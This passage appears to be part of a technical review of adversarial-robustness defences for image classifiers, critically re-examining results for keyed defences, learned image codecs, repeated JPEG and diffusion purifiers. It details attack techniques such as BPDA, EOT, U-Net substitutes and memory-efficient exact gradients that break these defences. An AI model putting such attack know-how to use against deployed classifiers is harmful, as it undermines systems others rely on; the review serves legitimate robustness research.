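A keyed defence needs at least two robust accuracies, one for an attacker who has everything except the key and one for an attacker who also has the key. The difference between them shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the key secret. An attacker who knows the order of a pixel shuffle can send gradients through it exactly, so the classifier should be about as easy to fool as an ordinary one. LINAC's robust accuracy against an attacker with the key is an open question. Rusu and colleagues report no attack that uses the key, but anyone can test one because they published both the key and the weights.

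Low accuracy against an attacker who knows the key does not by itself make a keyed defence worthless, since ciphers also fail completely once the key is known. It does mean that the defence depends entirely on the key staying secret, and the defender should have to show that this secrecy is enough. Accuracy against an attacker without the key should therefore be measured with the strongest attacks that the threat model permits, including a bypass trained on the stolen weights and, if outsiders can submit images, queries answered under the right key. The defender should also state how many keys are really possible, how well a nearly correct key works, and how long it takes to retrain the classifier after a leak.

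## Learned codecs: a 2025 claim and its retest by the same group

Without a key or a fresh random draw, a preprocessing defence can protect a classifier only through what it does to the image, and JPEG does too little. Learned codecs change the image more thoroughly. An encoder network E turns the image into a compact set of numbers, a rounding step Q makes them cheap to store, and a decoder network G builds a new picture from them. The whole preprocessing step is therefore

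g(x) = G(Q(E(x)))

Engineers train E and G together on ordinary photographs. The codec learns which details matter most, and some codecs also learn to invent plausible detail to replace what they discard.

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (April 2025), Räber, Plesner and colleagues thought that a learned codec tuned to human vision would make a good defence. Earlier work had suggested that classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that people don't use, and that adversarial perturbations exploit them. Such a codec might discard those patterns and keep the rest of the image. The paper reported promising results and recommended compressing each image several times. By August the same four researchers, all at ETH Zürich, had retested the idea with stronger attacks and found that much of the apparent protection was due to testing with weak attacks.

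### Three codecs and fifty rounds

The April paper compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC. ELIC is trained to reproduce the original as closely as possible for a given file size. HiFiC is also trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its reconstructions from real photographs, which pushes the codec towards natural-looking pictures. Both used about 0.15 bits per pixel, a fifth of JPEG's rate.

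The test images came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten steps of iterative FGSM at 8/255. The unaware attacker computed gradients through the classifier alone, and the informed attacker computed them through the codec as well.

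| Defence | ResNet-50, unaware | ResNet-50, informed | ViT, unaware | ViT, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| JPEG | 98 | 21 | 56 | 4 |
| ELIC | 98 | 28 | 97 | 20 |
| HiFiC | 96 | 20 | 98 | 8 |

The learned codecs clearly beat JPEG when they protected ViT from an unaware attacker. Against an informed attacker on ResNet-50, HiFiC did no better than JPEG, and ELIC did only slightly better except at 4/255, where its lead was larger (54% against 28%). The abstract says that the methods "maintain substantial effectiveness" in this setting, but the table better fits the discussion, which says that the informed attack greatly diminishes their effectiveness.

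Repeated compression appeared to help far more. With one round of JPEG, the informed attack at 8/255 left ResNet-50 with 21% accuracy. Three rounds raised this to 75%, five to 93% and fifty to 99%, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Seven rounds of ELIC or HiFiC reached only about 40%, and the gradient computation became too large to test more rounds. Räber and colleagues concluded that repeated JPEG gave the most practical balance of robustness and image quality.

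The fifty-round result should have raised suspicion, because accuracy stayed at 99% even when the attack budget was doubled to 16/255. An attacker who knew the whole defence and could change every pixel value by up to 16 levels fooled the classifier on almost no images. JPEG discards fine detail, but a change of that size can easily alter the coarse patterns it keeps.

### Earlier attempts to compress and restore

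Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues had already tested repeated JPEG in *(Compress and Restore)N* (2022), attacking it with BPDA and using the identity in the backward pass. Three rounds of JPEG defended no better than one. They explained that the image is still close to the original after three rounds, so the identity remains a good substitute for the compression.

They therefore added a network that repairs the image after each compression. Their full defence picks a random JPEG quality between 20 and 60, compresses the image, restores it with whichever of three networks best suits that quality, then repeats the process. On images ResNet-50 had originally classified correctly, BPDA with EOT at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 31.7% when the defence used three rounds at a fixed quality of 40. With random qualities and the matching networks, accuracy was 91.4%.

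That higher figure is doubtful. Without EOT, the attack on the random version left 86.5% accuracy, so averaging over ten draws apparently weakened the attack. Ferrari and colleagues argue that switching between networks makes the average gradient hard to estimate. That may be true, but it doesn't show that adversarial images are rare. They also describe their method as embracing gradient obfuscation, but in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke defences that relied on it.

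ComDefend, another forerunner, replaced JPEG with a trained compression network and added a second network to restore the image. Ferrari and colleagues quote 77% accuracy for it on clean images and 61% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, when its inventors trained it only on clean images. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) also uses a compression network, and concedes that each of its defences is vulnerable to an attacker who knows exactly how that defence works. It proposes switching defences, because an attack tailored to one was weak against another.

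### Distortion and realism

The August retest, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, argues that the important property of a codec is its realism. The usual way to judge a codec is by its distortion, the average difference between each image x and its reconstruction x̂:

D = E[ Δ(x, x̂) ]

Here Δ might be the squared difference between pixel values. Realism compares the two collections of images as a whole:

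R = −d( p_x̂ , p_x )

The distribution p_x describes natural images and p_x̂ describes the codec's reconstructions of them. The divergence d is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different, so the highest possible realism is zero.

The two measures can conflict. Suppose a patch of grass contains pixels with values of 100 or 140, equally often, and compression discards which pixel had which value. A codec that minimises squared error returns 120 every time. Its average squared error is 400, but no pixel in the real grass has a value of 120. A codec that picks 100 or 140 at random is right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, so its average squared error is 800, but its output has the same distribution as the real grass. The first codec produces a smooth green blur, while the second produces realistic grass with the blades in the wrong places.

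Codec designers balance the two in the training loss:

L = L_rate + λ·D − β·R

L_rate is the estimated file size, λ sets the weight on distortion and β sets the weight on realism. Hyperprior, ELIC and JPEG have no realism term. HiFiC has one, as do two newer codecs, MRIC and CRDR, in which the user can choose β after training. Räber and colleagues could therefore compare low and high realism within one codec, using β as their measure of realism.

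They suggest that realism might protect a classifier by avoiding compression artefacts, which can confuse the classifier even without an attack. The invented detail may also obscure the attacker's perturbation.

### Five ways to attack a codec

The retest used ImageNet's 1,000 classes and, for most measurements, its full validation set. Besides attacking the classifier alone, Räber and colleagues tried five attacks that take account of the codec. In four of them, the real codec produces the image z = g(x), v is the gradient of the classifier's loss at z, and the attacker has to convert v into a gradient with respect to x. These four attacks differ in the derivatives they use for this. As before, J stands for a matrix of derivatives.

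| Attack | Direction the attacker follows | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | J_g(x)ᵀ · v, the codec's own derivatives | 10 |
| Straight-through BPDA | v, as if the codec changed nothing | 10 |
| U-Net BPDA | J_h(x)ᵀ · v, where h is a U-Net trained to imitate the codec | 100 |
| Varied realism | the codec's derivatives at another setting, β′ | 10 |
| Attack on the reconstruction | the gradient of the squared error between x and g(x) | 20 |

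For U-Net BPDA, the group trained the substitute for 20 epochs to match the codec's output. They added noise to the images in three of every four training passes so that the substitute would also learn how the codec treats attacked images. This addresses the earlier worry about substitutes that imitate a transformation only on clean images.

The varied-realism attack requires a codec with an adjustable β. The defence always runs at its own β, while the attacker tries the gradients from several other values and keeps the most damaging one. If invented texture makes the gradient erratic, a lower β may give the attacker a better direction.

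The attack on the reconstruction does not use the label. It is designed to make the codec produce a badly distorted picture, which the attacker hopes the classifier will misclassify.

The results below are ResNet-50's accuracy, in per cent, at 4/255. ResNet-50 scores about 81% on clean images without a codec.

| Defence | No attack | Unaware PGD | White-box PGD | Straight-through | U-Net | Reconstruction | Varied realism |
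|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 | 68.67 | – |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 | 78.82 | – |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 16.43 | 40.00 | 17.98 | 54.48 | – |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 | 59.20 | – |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80 | 51.04 | 26.68 | – | – | – | 26.68 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06 | 59.28 | 39.00 | – | – | – | 39.60 |
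| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 | 41.28 | 16.30 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 | 55.67 | 34.50 |

The attack that used the codec's own derivatives was strongest against HiFiC and ELIC, while the one that used the U-Net was strongest against JPEG and Hyperprior. The attack on the reconstruction was weak against every codec, so a visibly altered picture evidently does not necessarily mislead the classifier.

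### Hyperprior and its useless gradient

U-Net BPDA reduced Hyperprior's accuracy to 0.98%. A tester who ran only white-box PGD would have declared Hyperprior the best defence in the table, because it kept 78.84% accuracy under that attack, slightly more than on clean images. White-box PGD must have been a poor attack, because one that ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 48.76%, and an informed attacker can always run that attack too.

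Räber and colleagues then checked whether Hyperprior's gradient contained any information. They replaced it with a random vector and ran 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 images. At 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with the random vector. At 16/255, the random vector lowered accuracy slightly more, to 76.58%, compared with 77.84% for the real gradient.

The group doesn't say why the gradient fails. Rounding is a plausible cause, because a learned codec rounds its encoded numbers just as JPEG rounds its coefficients. If the software gives that step a derivative of zero, PGD stays at its random starting point, and the result is much like adding a little noise. ELIC and CRDR also round their numbers, yet their gradients work, so the cause may be the particular software rather than learned compression in general.

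Hyperprior also shows why a mild codec makes a poor defence. It lowers the classifier's clean accuracy by only two percentage points, which suggests that its output is very close to its input. A perturbation therefore probably passes through almost as intact as the image.

### Why fifty rounds of JPEG looked so strong

In the retest, Räber and colleagues also explained the best result from April. They again put fifty rounds of JPEG in front of ResNet-50, but let the attacker compute gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

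| Rounds in the defence | No attack | Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.92 | 50 | 67.92 |
| 50 | 69.92 | 10 | 58.76 |
| 50 | 69.92 | 5 | 43.56 |
| 50 | 69.92 | 1 | 7.10 |
| 1 | 71.54 | 1 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 71.54 | 25 | 68.14 |
| 0 | 80.64 | 25 | 78.94 |

When the attacker used the exact gradient through all fifty rounds, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by two points. With the gradient through a single round, it lowered accuracy to 7.10%, so the other 49 rounds of compression added 1.6 points. The last row shows that a classifier with no defence appears almost perfectly robust if the attacker computes gradients through 25 rounds of JPEG that the classifier doesn't apply.

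The long gradient may fail because repeated use of Shin and Song's smooth rounding, which the retest used for JPEG, can quickly shrink a gradient to almost nothing. In the earlier example, smooth rounding changed a coefficient to about 2.03, with a derivative of 0.29. In a second round, the value starts only 0.03 from a whole number, so the derivative is 3 · 0.03², or about 0.003. By the chain rule, the derivative across both rounds is the product of the two, about 0.0008. After a third round it is about two trillionths, and a few rounds later it is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. This simplified calculation ignores the colour conversion and clipping between rounds.

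PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it could still work if every coefficient's contribution shrank equally, but the contributions shrink at very different rates. If the coefficient in the example had started 0.45 from a whole number, its derivative would have been twice as large after one round and about eighteen times as large after two. A few coefficients near rounding thresholds soon dominate the gradient, and even their contributions eventually vanish.

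The gradient through one round works because further rounds barely change the image. Once JPEG has rounded a coefficient to a multiple of its quantisation step, compressing again at the same quality mostly leaves it there. One round is therefore an excellent approximation of fifty for BPDA. Liu and colleagues had used the same property in their two-pass defence, but with the first pass before the attack. Because all fifty rounds here come after the attack, the attacker only has to get past the first.

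### CRDR under more steps

CRDR at high realism is the strongest candidate for a defence that works, since none of the attacks broke it at 4/255. The unaware attack left 59.80% of images correctly classified, and ten steps of white-box PGD left 35.88%. Most of the retest's comparisons stop at ten steps, but Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on CRDR, using 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
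|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 | 1.70 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

Increasing the attack from ten steps to 400 nearly halved high-realism CRDR's accuracy at 4/255, to 19.22%, and cut it by almost three quarters at 8/255, so ten steps were clearly too few. The attack that was unaware of the defence left accuracy at 59.80%, about three times the 19.22% left by the informed attack with 400 steps.

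At 4/255 the curve has almost levelled off, since the last doubling of steps removed less than one point. Running this attack for more steps would probably remove little more, though a different attack might.

### Does realism protect a classifier?

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives a codec real robustness, and their abstract states that the effect "is not due to gradient masking". Their best evidence is the comparison between the high-realism and low-realism versions of CRDR. After a 400-step attack at 4/255, the high-realism version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version keeps 17%, so the high-realism version's higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage under attack. Longer attacks narrowed the gap between the two versions in percentage points but not the ratio between them.

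The effect also appears in MRIC, which may offer a cleaner comparison because it lets the user change the realism of the decoded picture at a fixed file size. Under a ten-step attack at 4/255, high realism keeps 62% of clean accuracy and low realism 51%, a smaller difference than CRDR's 58% and 35%. There are no 400-step results for MRIC. For both codecs, robust accuracy rose steadily as Räber and colleagues increased β, whereas more distortion helped only up to a point.

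The evidence across different codecs is much weaker. The retest's main comparison uses Hyperprior and HiFiC as the low- and high-realism versions of one design, and the best attacks reduce accuracy to 0.98% and 11.83% respectively. But Hyperprior lowers clean accuracy by two points and HiFiC by nineteen, so the two evidently also differ in how much they alter the image. ELIC, which has no realism term, kept 16.43% accuracy at 4/255, more than HiFiC, with nearly the same clean accuracy. At 8/255, ELIC kept less than HiFiC, 4.98% against 6.65%. The 4/255 result contradicts the retest's statement that ELIC consistently does worse than the high-realism codecs.

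There is also more gradient masking than the abstract implies. Räber and colleagues looked for it by plotting how the loss changes around an attacked image, since a rough loss surface makes it hard for PGD to find a successful attack. They measured roughness by the standard deviation of the loss, which was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. As they point out, raising the realism didn't make the surface rougher. But both CRDR surfaces are about six times as rough as the bare classifier's, so CRDR itself may well be masking gradients.

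The varied-realism attack suggests more directly that realism makes the gradient slightly less useful. At 8/255 and ten steps, high-realism CRDR kept about 24% against its own gradient (β = 5.12) and 21.18% against the low-realism gradient (β = 0.64). The low-realism version was most vulnerable to its own gradient. MRIC showed the same pattern, although switching to the low-realism gradient lowered its high-realism result by less than a point. A loss of two or three points can't explain the whole advantage of high realism, but Räber and colleagues don't report a 400-step attack using the low-realism gradient.

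When the group ran CRDR several times in a row, the best attack again used fewer rounds of compression than the defence, revealing more gradient masking. They acknowledge that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking" that standard PGD does not fully overcome, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

They also use an unequal comparison to suggest that large perturbations make the codec's true gradient less reliable. At 16/255, high-realism CRDR kept 7.98% accuracy under U-Net BPDA with 100 steps and 13.93% under white-box PGD with only ten. With 100 steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.54% on the smaller set of images, so the true gradient gave the stronger attack. This correction helps their case because it removes one sign of masking.

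The accuracy reported at 4/255 is also likely too high because the retest reports each attack separately. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an image as correct only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools images 1 and 2 out of four, and another fools images 2 and 3. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both leaves only 25%. The accuracy under the strongest single attack on each codec is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under all the attacks combined. All of the attacks on the classifier's label also used cross-entropy loss, so attacks with a different objective might do better.

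Räber and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, which they list as a limitation. This doesn't matter much for the main comparison, because the gap between low and high realism is over eleven points, while an accuracy near 19% measured on 5,000 images has a sampling error of about half a point. It matters more for small differences, such as between the 39.00% and 39.60% accuracy that two attacks left for high-realism MRIC. More random starts might also have strengthened the attack, because the attacker can keep the best result for each image.

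### CRDR in front of robust classifiers

If CRDR removed adversarial perturbations, it should also help a classifier that already resists some of them. Räber and colleagues write that purification should work independently of any robustness in the classifier. They put CRDR in front of eleven classifiers from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking. All eleven were adversarially trained, meaning their training included attacked images. CRDR lowered accuracy for every classifier at every budget. The three with the highest accuracy at 4/255 are given as examples, with the result without CRDR first in each pair.

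| Classifier | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai, MixedNUTS | 81.48 / 80.12 | 70.66 / 66.76 | 51.10 / 46.04 |
| Amini, Swin-L | 78.98 / 77.10 | 65.12 / 60.18 | 49.42 / 41.66 |
| Xu, Swin-L | 79.40 / 77.30 | 62.32 / 57.00 | 42.20 / 35.86 |

CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven classifiers, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images, 3.9 to 6.0 points under attack at 4/255, and 5.1 to 7.8 points at 8/255. The loss of clean accuracy can't account for all of the loss under attack, so CRDR seems to have made these classifiers easier to fool.

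Räber and colleagues offer two explanations and leave it to future work to decide between them. Compression may discard features that robust classifiers have learnt to use, or these classifiers may have become too specialised in clean ImageNet pictures and the kind of noise that PGD produces. Neither explanation fits easily with the idea that a realistic codec turns an attacked image back into the kind of natural image a classifier handles well. However, they used a high-quality setting for this test, which discards less of the image and probably less of the perturbation too.

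Without any codec, the robustly trained classifiers kept 58% to 71% accuracy at 4/255, while an ordinary ResNet-50 behind high-realism CRDR kept 36% after ten attack steps and 19% after 400. The robust classifiers are mostly larger, newer networks and needed training that takes a lot of compute, whereas CRDR works with an existing classifier. These results give an operator who can use a robustly trained classifier little reason to choose the codec instead.

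### What realism does to a perturbation

Perfect realism, as defined, doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker. R compares natural images with the codec's reconstructions of natural images. An attacker doesn't submit a typical natural image, so a codec can score perfectly on R and still turn an attacked picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog. Even a natural image can get the wrong label; ResNet-50, for example, misclassifies about a fifth of ImageNet's own photographs. Räber and colleagues call perfect realism "an ideal defense" because it would return every input to the distribution of natural images, but that wouldn't ensure the correct label.

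The codecs in the retest are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same invented texture, and an informed attacker can compute it exactly. In the examples that Räber and colleagues show, perturbations against CRDR gather along the edges of objects instead of spreading over the picture, and at high realism the attack also changes the invented texture. Realism may limit the changes an attacker can get through the codec, but it also adds texture that the attacker can manipulate.

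Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, give some reason to doubt that realistic codecs remove perturbations. They attacked ten families of learned codecs and measured the damage mainly in the reconstructed pictures. For an image quality score S, a codec C and an attacked image x′, they computed

Δ = S(x, x′) − S(C(x), C(x′))

A positive Δ means that the clean and attacked pictures look less alike after compression than before, so the codec has magnified the perturbation. Bychkov and colleagues aimed attacks at the reconstruction and measured similarity with VMAF, a quality score designed to match human judgement. The average Δ was 3.6 for Hyperprior, 11.9 for ELIC and 15.6 for HiFiC. CDC, which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had the highest at 40.1. They conclude that generative codecs are among the most vulnerable, though they note that these also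 tend to be larger, and size itself correlated strongly with vulnerability.

These results can be consistent with the retest, because the stability of a reconstruction does not determine whether a classifier labels it correctly. Hyperprior magnifies perturbations very little in the benchmark, yet U-Net BPDA reduced the accuracy of a classifier behind it to almost zero. A codec that passes a perturbation on unchanged can have a low Δ and offer no protection. By contrast, the benchmark's attacks change HiFiC's reconstructions considerably, but the retest's attack on the reconstruction lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only two points.

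The benchmark includes neither CRDR nor MRIC, so it doesn't refute the advantage of high realism within those codecs. It is evidence against the explanation that realism works by discarding perturbations. The perturbation may instead survive as a change of texture that often doesn't change the predicted label. In that case the protection depends on how the classifier responds to texture the codec invents, and an attack designed around that response might remove more of the 19% that remains.

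## Diffusion purification: when a full attack is expensive

Räber and colleagues left codecs built on diffusion models out of their retest because attacking them would have taken too much computation. The same problem affects tests of diffusion purifiers, which use this type of image generator to clean an image before classification. In 2022 one such purifier seemed to protect a classifier better than adversarial training did, with about 71% accuracy under attack. By 2026 attackers had found better ways to compute the purifier's gradient, and accuracy under attack had fallen to about 42%.

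### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learnt to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start this process partway through. Their purifier, DiffPure, first adds noise to the input x:

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

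Here n contains a random draw from a normal distribution for each pixel value, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, adding a little fresh randomness at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

On a common noise schedule, α is about 0.90 after 100 of the 1,000 steps. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 41 on the usual 0–255 scale. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 on the same scale.

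DiffPure therefore resembles a codec with high realism. The noise obscures faint detail, much as quantisation rounds it away, and the model generates plausible detail to replace it. Unlike the codecs in the retest, which are deterministic, DiffPure returns a different picture each time it processes the same input.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as the noise increases, but not how alike they become. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, some up and some down. After the scaling by √α, this perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 420 levels, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 41. The noise therefore hasn't erased the perturbation, and anyone who knew its pattern could still detect it easily, although the diffusion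 model isn't given that pattern.

The second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the clean image and the purified one. The bound is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise, which is why Nie and colleagues recommend a moderate amount. Since the bound is never smaller than the perturbation, the theorem can't show that purification removes any of it.

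### DiffPure and a better gradient

An informed attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step. Standard software computes it by storing the network's internal values from each step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Developers of earlier purifiers avoided the problem by using approximate gradients or black-box attacks.

For a stronger test, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backwards to reconstruct the earlier images and compute the gradient. The result is exact only if the solver is exact. For example, if each forward step multiplies a value by 1.1, and the approximate backward step multiplies by 0.9 instead of dividing by 1.1, each pair of steps loses 1%, and after 20 steps the reconstructed value is 18% too small.

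Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and claimed a lead of up to 5.44 percentage points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, quote the original CIFAR-10 result as 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% under attack at 8/255.

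A year later, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes the gradient through this shorter process, which fits in memory, and uses the resulting image against the full purifier. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

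| Gradient and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5% |
| Adjoint method, PGD with EOT | 74.4% |
| Surrogate process, AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Surrogate process, PGD with EOT | 46.8% |

The last attack lowered accuracy almost 28 points further than the adjoint method did, a gap far larger than DiffPure's claimed lead. AutoAttack, the usual test for adversarially trained classifiers, was weaker than plain PGD with EOT. BPDA was the weakest, despite its success against JPEG, because its usual substitute, the identity, does not reflect which changes survive purification.

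Lee and Kim found similar drops for other defences. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%, and that of DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0%. A third defence, SODEF, appeared to raise its classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.7% to 57.8% when the attack used the adjoint method to compute gradients. With direct gradients, accuracy was only 49.3%, so SODEF had made the classifier easier to fool.

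### Recomputing what doesn't fit in memory

The surrogate process still gives only an approximate gradient. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a purifier of its own, reports that a stronger attack reduced DiffPure to 45.83% in *ADBM*'s evaluation. Du and colleagues compute the exact gradient using gradient checkpointing, an established technique that trades memory for time:

1. The attacker runs the purifier normally and saves the image and the random noise at every step, but none of the network's internal values.
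2. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the purified image.
3. The attacker reloads the image and noise from the last denoising step, reruns that single step, and uses its derivatives to carry the gradient back to the step's input.
4. The attacker discards the internal values and repeats this for each earlier step until the gradient reaches the original image.

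By the chain rule, the third stage computes

∇L(xₜ) = Jₜᵀ · ∇L(xₜ₋₁)

where Jₜ holds the derivatives of the denoising step that turns xₜ into xₜ₋₁. The attacker must save the noise because a fresh draw would produce a different sequence of images, and the gradient would no longer match the loss. Saving it takes little space. For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 steps, the images and noise come to about 2.5 megabytes. Du and colleagues checked that their gradients matched those from the ordinary method almost exactly.

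Purification is random, so even an exact gradient from one run is only a noisy estimate for the next, and the attacker also needs EOT to average over runs. Du and colleagues used 20 runs at each of 100 attack steps. With 100 denoising steps per run, that is 200,000 denoising steps per image, and the attacker has to repeat each one to compute the gradient.

The attack left DiffPure with about 42% accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Du and colleagues reran the surrogate attack on the same images, and it left DiffPure with 50.6%. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind the purifier scored 22%, compared with the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues had reported. That gap is several times the sampling error, even with only 100 images.

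The exact attack took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint method 23, and the surrogate process 4. The adjoint approximation, which Nie and colleagues had adopted to make testing practical, was therefore slower than the exact attack as well as weaker. Some developers still test only with approximate gradients. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the surrogate process in all its experiments, on the grounds that the exact gradient is hard to compute efficiently.

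Du and colleagues also attacked the purifier from *Stochastic Security*, which nudges an image towards a more natural one over 1,500 steps. Hill and colleagues, who introduced it, had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Memory was not the only obstacle to a full attack on this purifier. Each step uses the gradient of a network, so an attacker has to differentiate that gradient again, and for the original network this second derivative is zero. Du and colleagues therefore trained a smooth version of the network, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 6.1%. The smooth version had kept 49.8% under BPDA, so the choice of attack made a large difference, but the 6.1% does not directly measure the original purifier's robustness.

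### Scoring a classifier that changes its answer

When a defence is random, the classifier may get an image wrong once by chance, yet some attackers stop at the first mistake and count it as a success. Du and colleagues instead save the final image, purify it 50 more times and average the classifier's outputs.

Du and colleagues applied this scoring to an earlier attack on purifiers, DiffAttack. *DiffAttack* (2023) had identified three obstacles: memory, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps. It reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure, but when they ran its code and scored the images over 50 runs, accuracy was 61.6%. The original score had evidently made the attack look stronger than it was.

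Averaging over runs can help or hurt the defender, because it amplifies whichever answer is more common. In a majority vote over 50 independent runs, an image that the classifier gets right on 60% of single runs will be classified correctly about 90% of the time, but one that it gets right on 40% of runs will be classified correctly only about 6% of the time. In Du and colleagues' PGD tests, averaging lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 43.5% to 41.8% at 8/255, but raised it from 70.0% to 77.7% against an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

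Averaging also makes the measurement steadier. When the team repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 5.4 points with one run per image and 1.7 points with 50.

The right score depends on how many times the system purifies each image. An operator who purifies each image once should report accuracy for a single run, along with the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated number of tries. The 50-run score applies to a system that purifies every image 50 times, which would take too much compute for most operators.

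### Sixty-four images

After breaking DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed a new purifier but tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. Räber and colleagues expected an attack designed for the new purifier to do better, and they attacked it themselves.

They first tried the U-Net attack that had reduced accuracy with the Hyperprior codec to 0.98%, this time training the U-Net to imitate the purifier. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without one. Lee and Kim had reported 42.15% at half that budget using PGD with EOT. So an attack built for one particular defence can be much weaker than a standard attack with good gradients.

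Räber and colleagues suspect that the U-Net could not capture the purifier's randomness, which fits how they trained it. A network trained to predict one picture when many are possible learns a blend of them, like the codec that returned smooth green for grass. An attacker can learn little from the gradient through that blend about any picture the purifier actually produces.

They also raised the budget to 64/255, which visibly damages an image. Accuracy fell to 12% under the U-Net attack and 27% under random noise. They call these results comparable and conclude that the gradient contained no usable signal. But if each figure comes from about 100 images, the difference is nearly three standard errors, so the U-Net probably learned something, though too little to help at realistic budgets. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours.

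Their second attempt used PGD with EOT and the purifier's own gradient. To fit the computation in memory, they weakened the purifier by cutting it to nine denoising steps. They attacked 64 images that the system had labelled correctly for 100 steps at 8/255, checking every image after each step.

| Measure | Share of the 64 images |
|---|---|
| Correct, averaged over steps 50 to 100 | 28.1% |
| Correct at the attack's best step | 21.9% |
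| Never misclassified in 100 steps | 14.1% |

For a share p of n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.281 and n = 64, this is 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 39%. Averaging over 50 steps reduces the effect of the purifier's randomness, but 64 images is still a small sample. The test shows that the attack works, but it is too imprecise to rank this purifier against another with similar accuracy.

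All 64 images were classified correctly before the attack, so these figures are not ordinary robust accuracies. Räber and colleagues multiply the 28.1% by the system's clean accuracy of 70.7%, which gives 19.9%.

The 14.1% figure corresponds to nine images. Räber and colleagues offer it as an estimate of worst-case robustness, which is reasonable if the attacker can try 100 times and needs to succeed only once. It would understate accuracy against a single attempt, because the classifier will probably misclassify an image at least once in 100 runs even if it rarely gets that image wrong.

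The attack ran for two days on two A100 processors, handling 16 images a day on each. At that rate, one A100 would take more than ten months to get through the 5,000 images that the group used for its longer attacks on CRDR, and over eight years for the full ImageNet validation set.

### A cheaper purifier as a stand-in

An attacker may not have to run the compute-heavy purifier at all. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used PGD with EOT to attack DDIM, a diffusion purifier that takes fewer steps and less compute, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers. They never used the target purifiers' gradients or outputs. At 4/255, the attack fooled the classifier behind the other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack.

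Lee and Kim's surrogate was a shortened version of the purifier under attack, so the attacker had to know which purifier was in use. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only that some purifier is present. They argue that purifiers share weaknesses because they are all designed to behave the same way, and they warn that switching between purifiers at random may not help.

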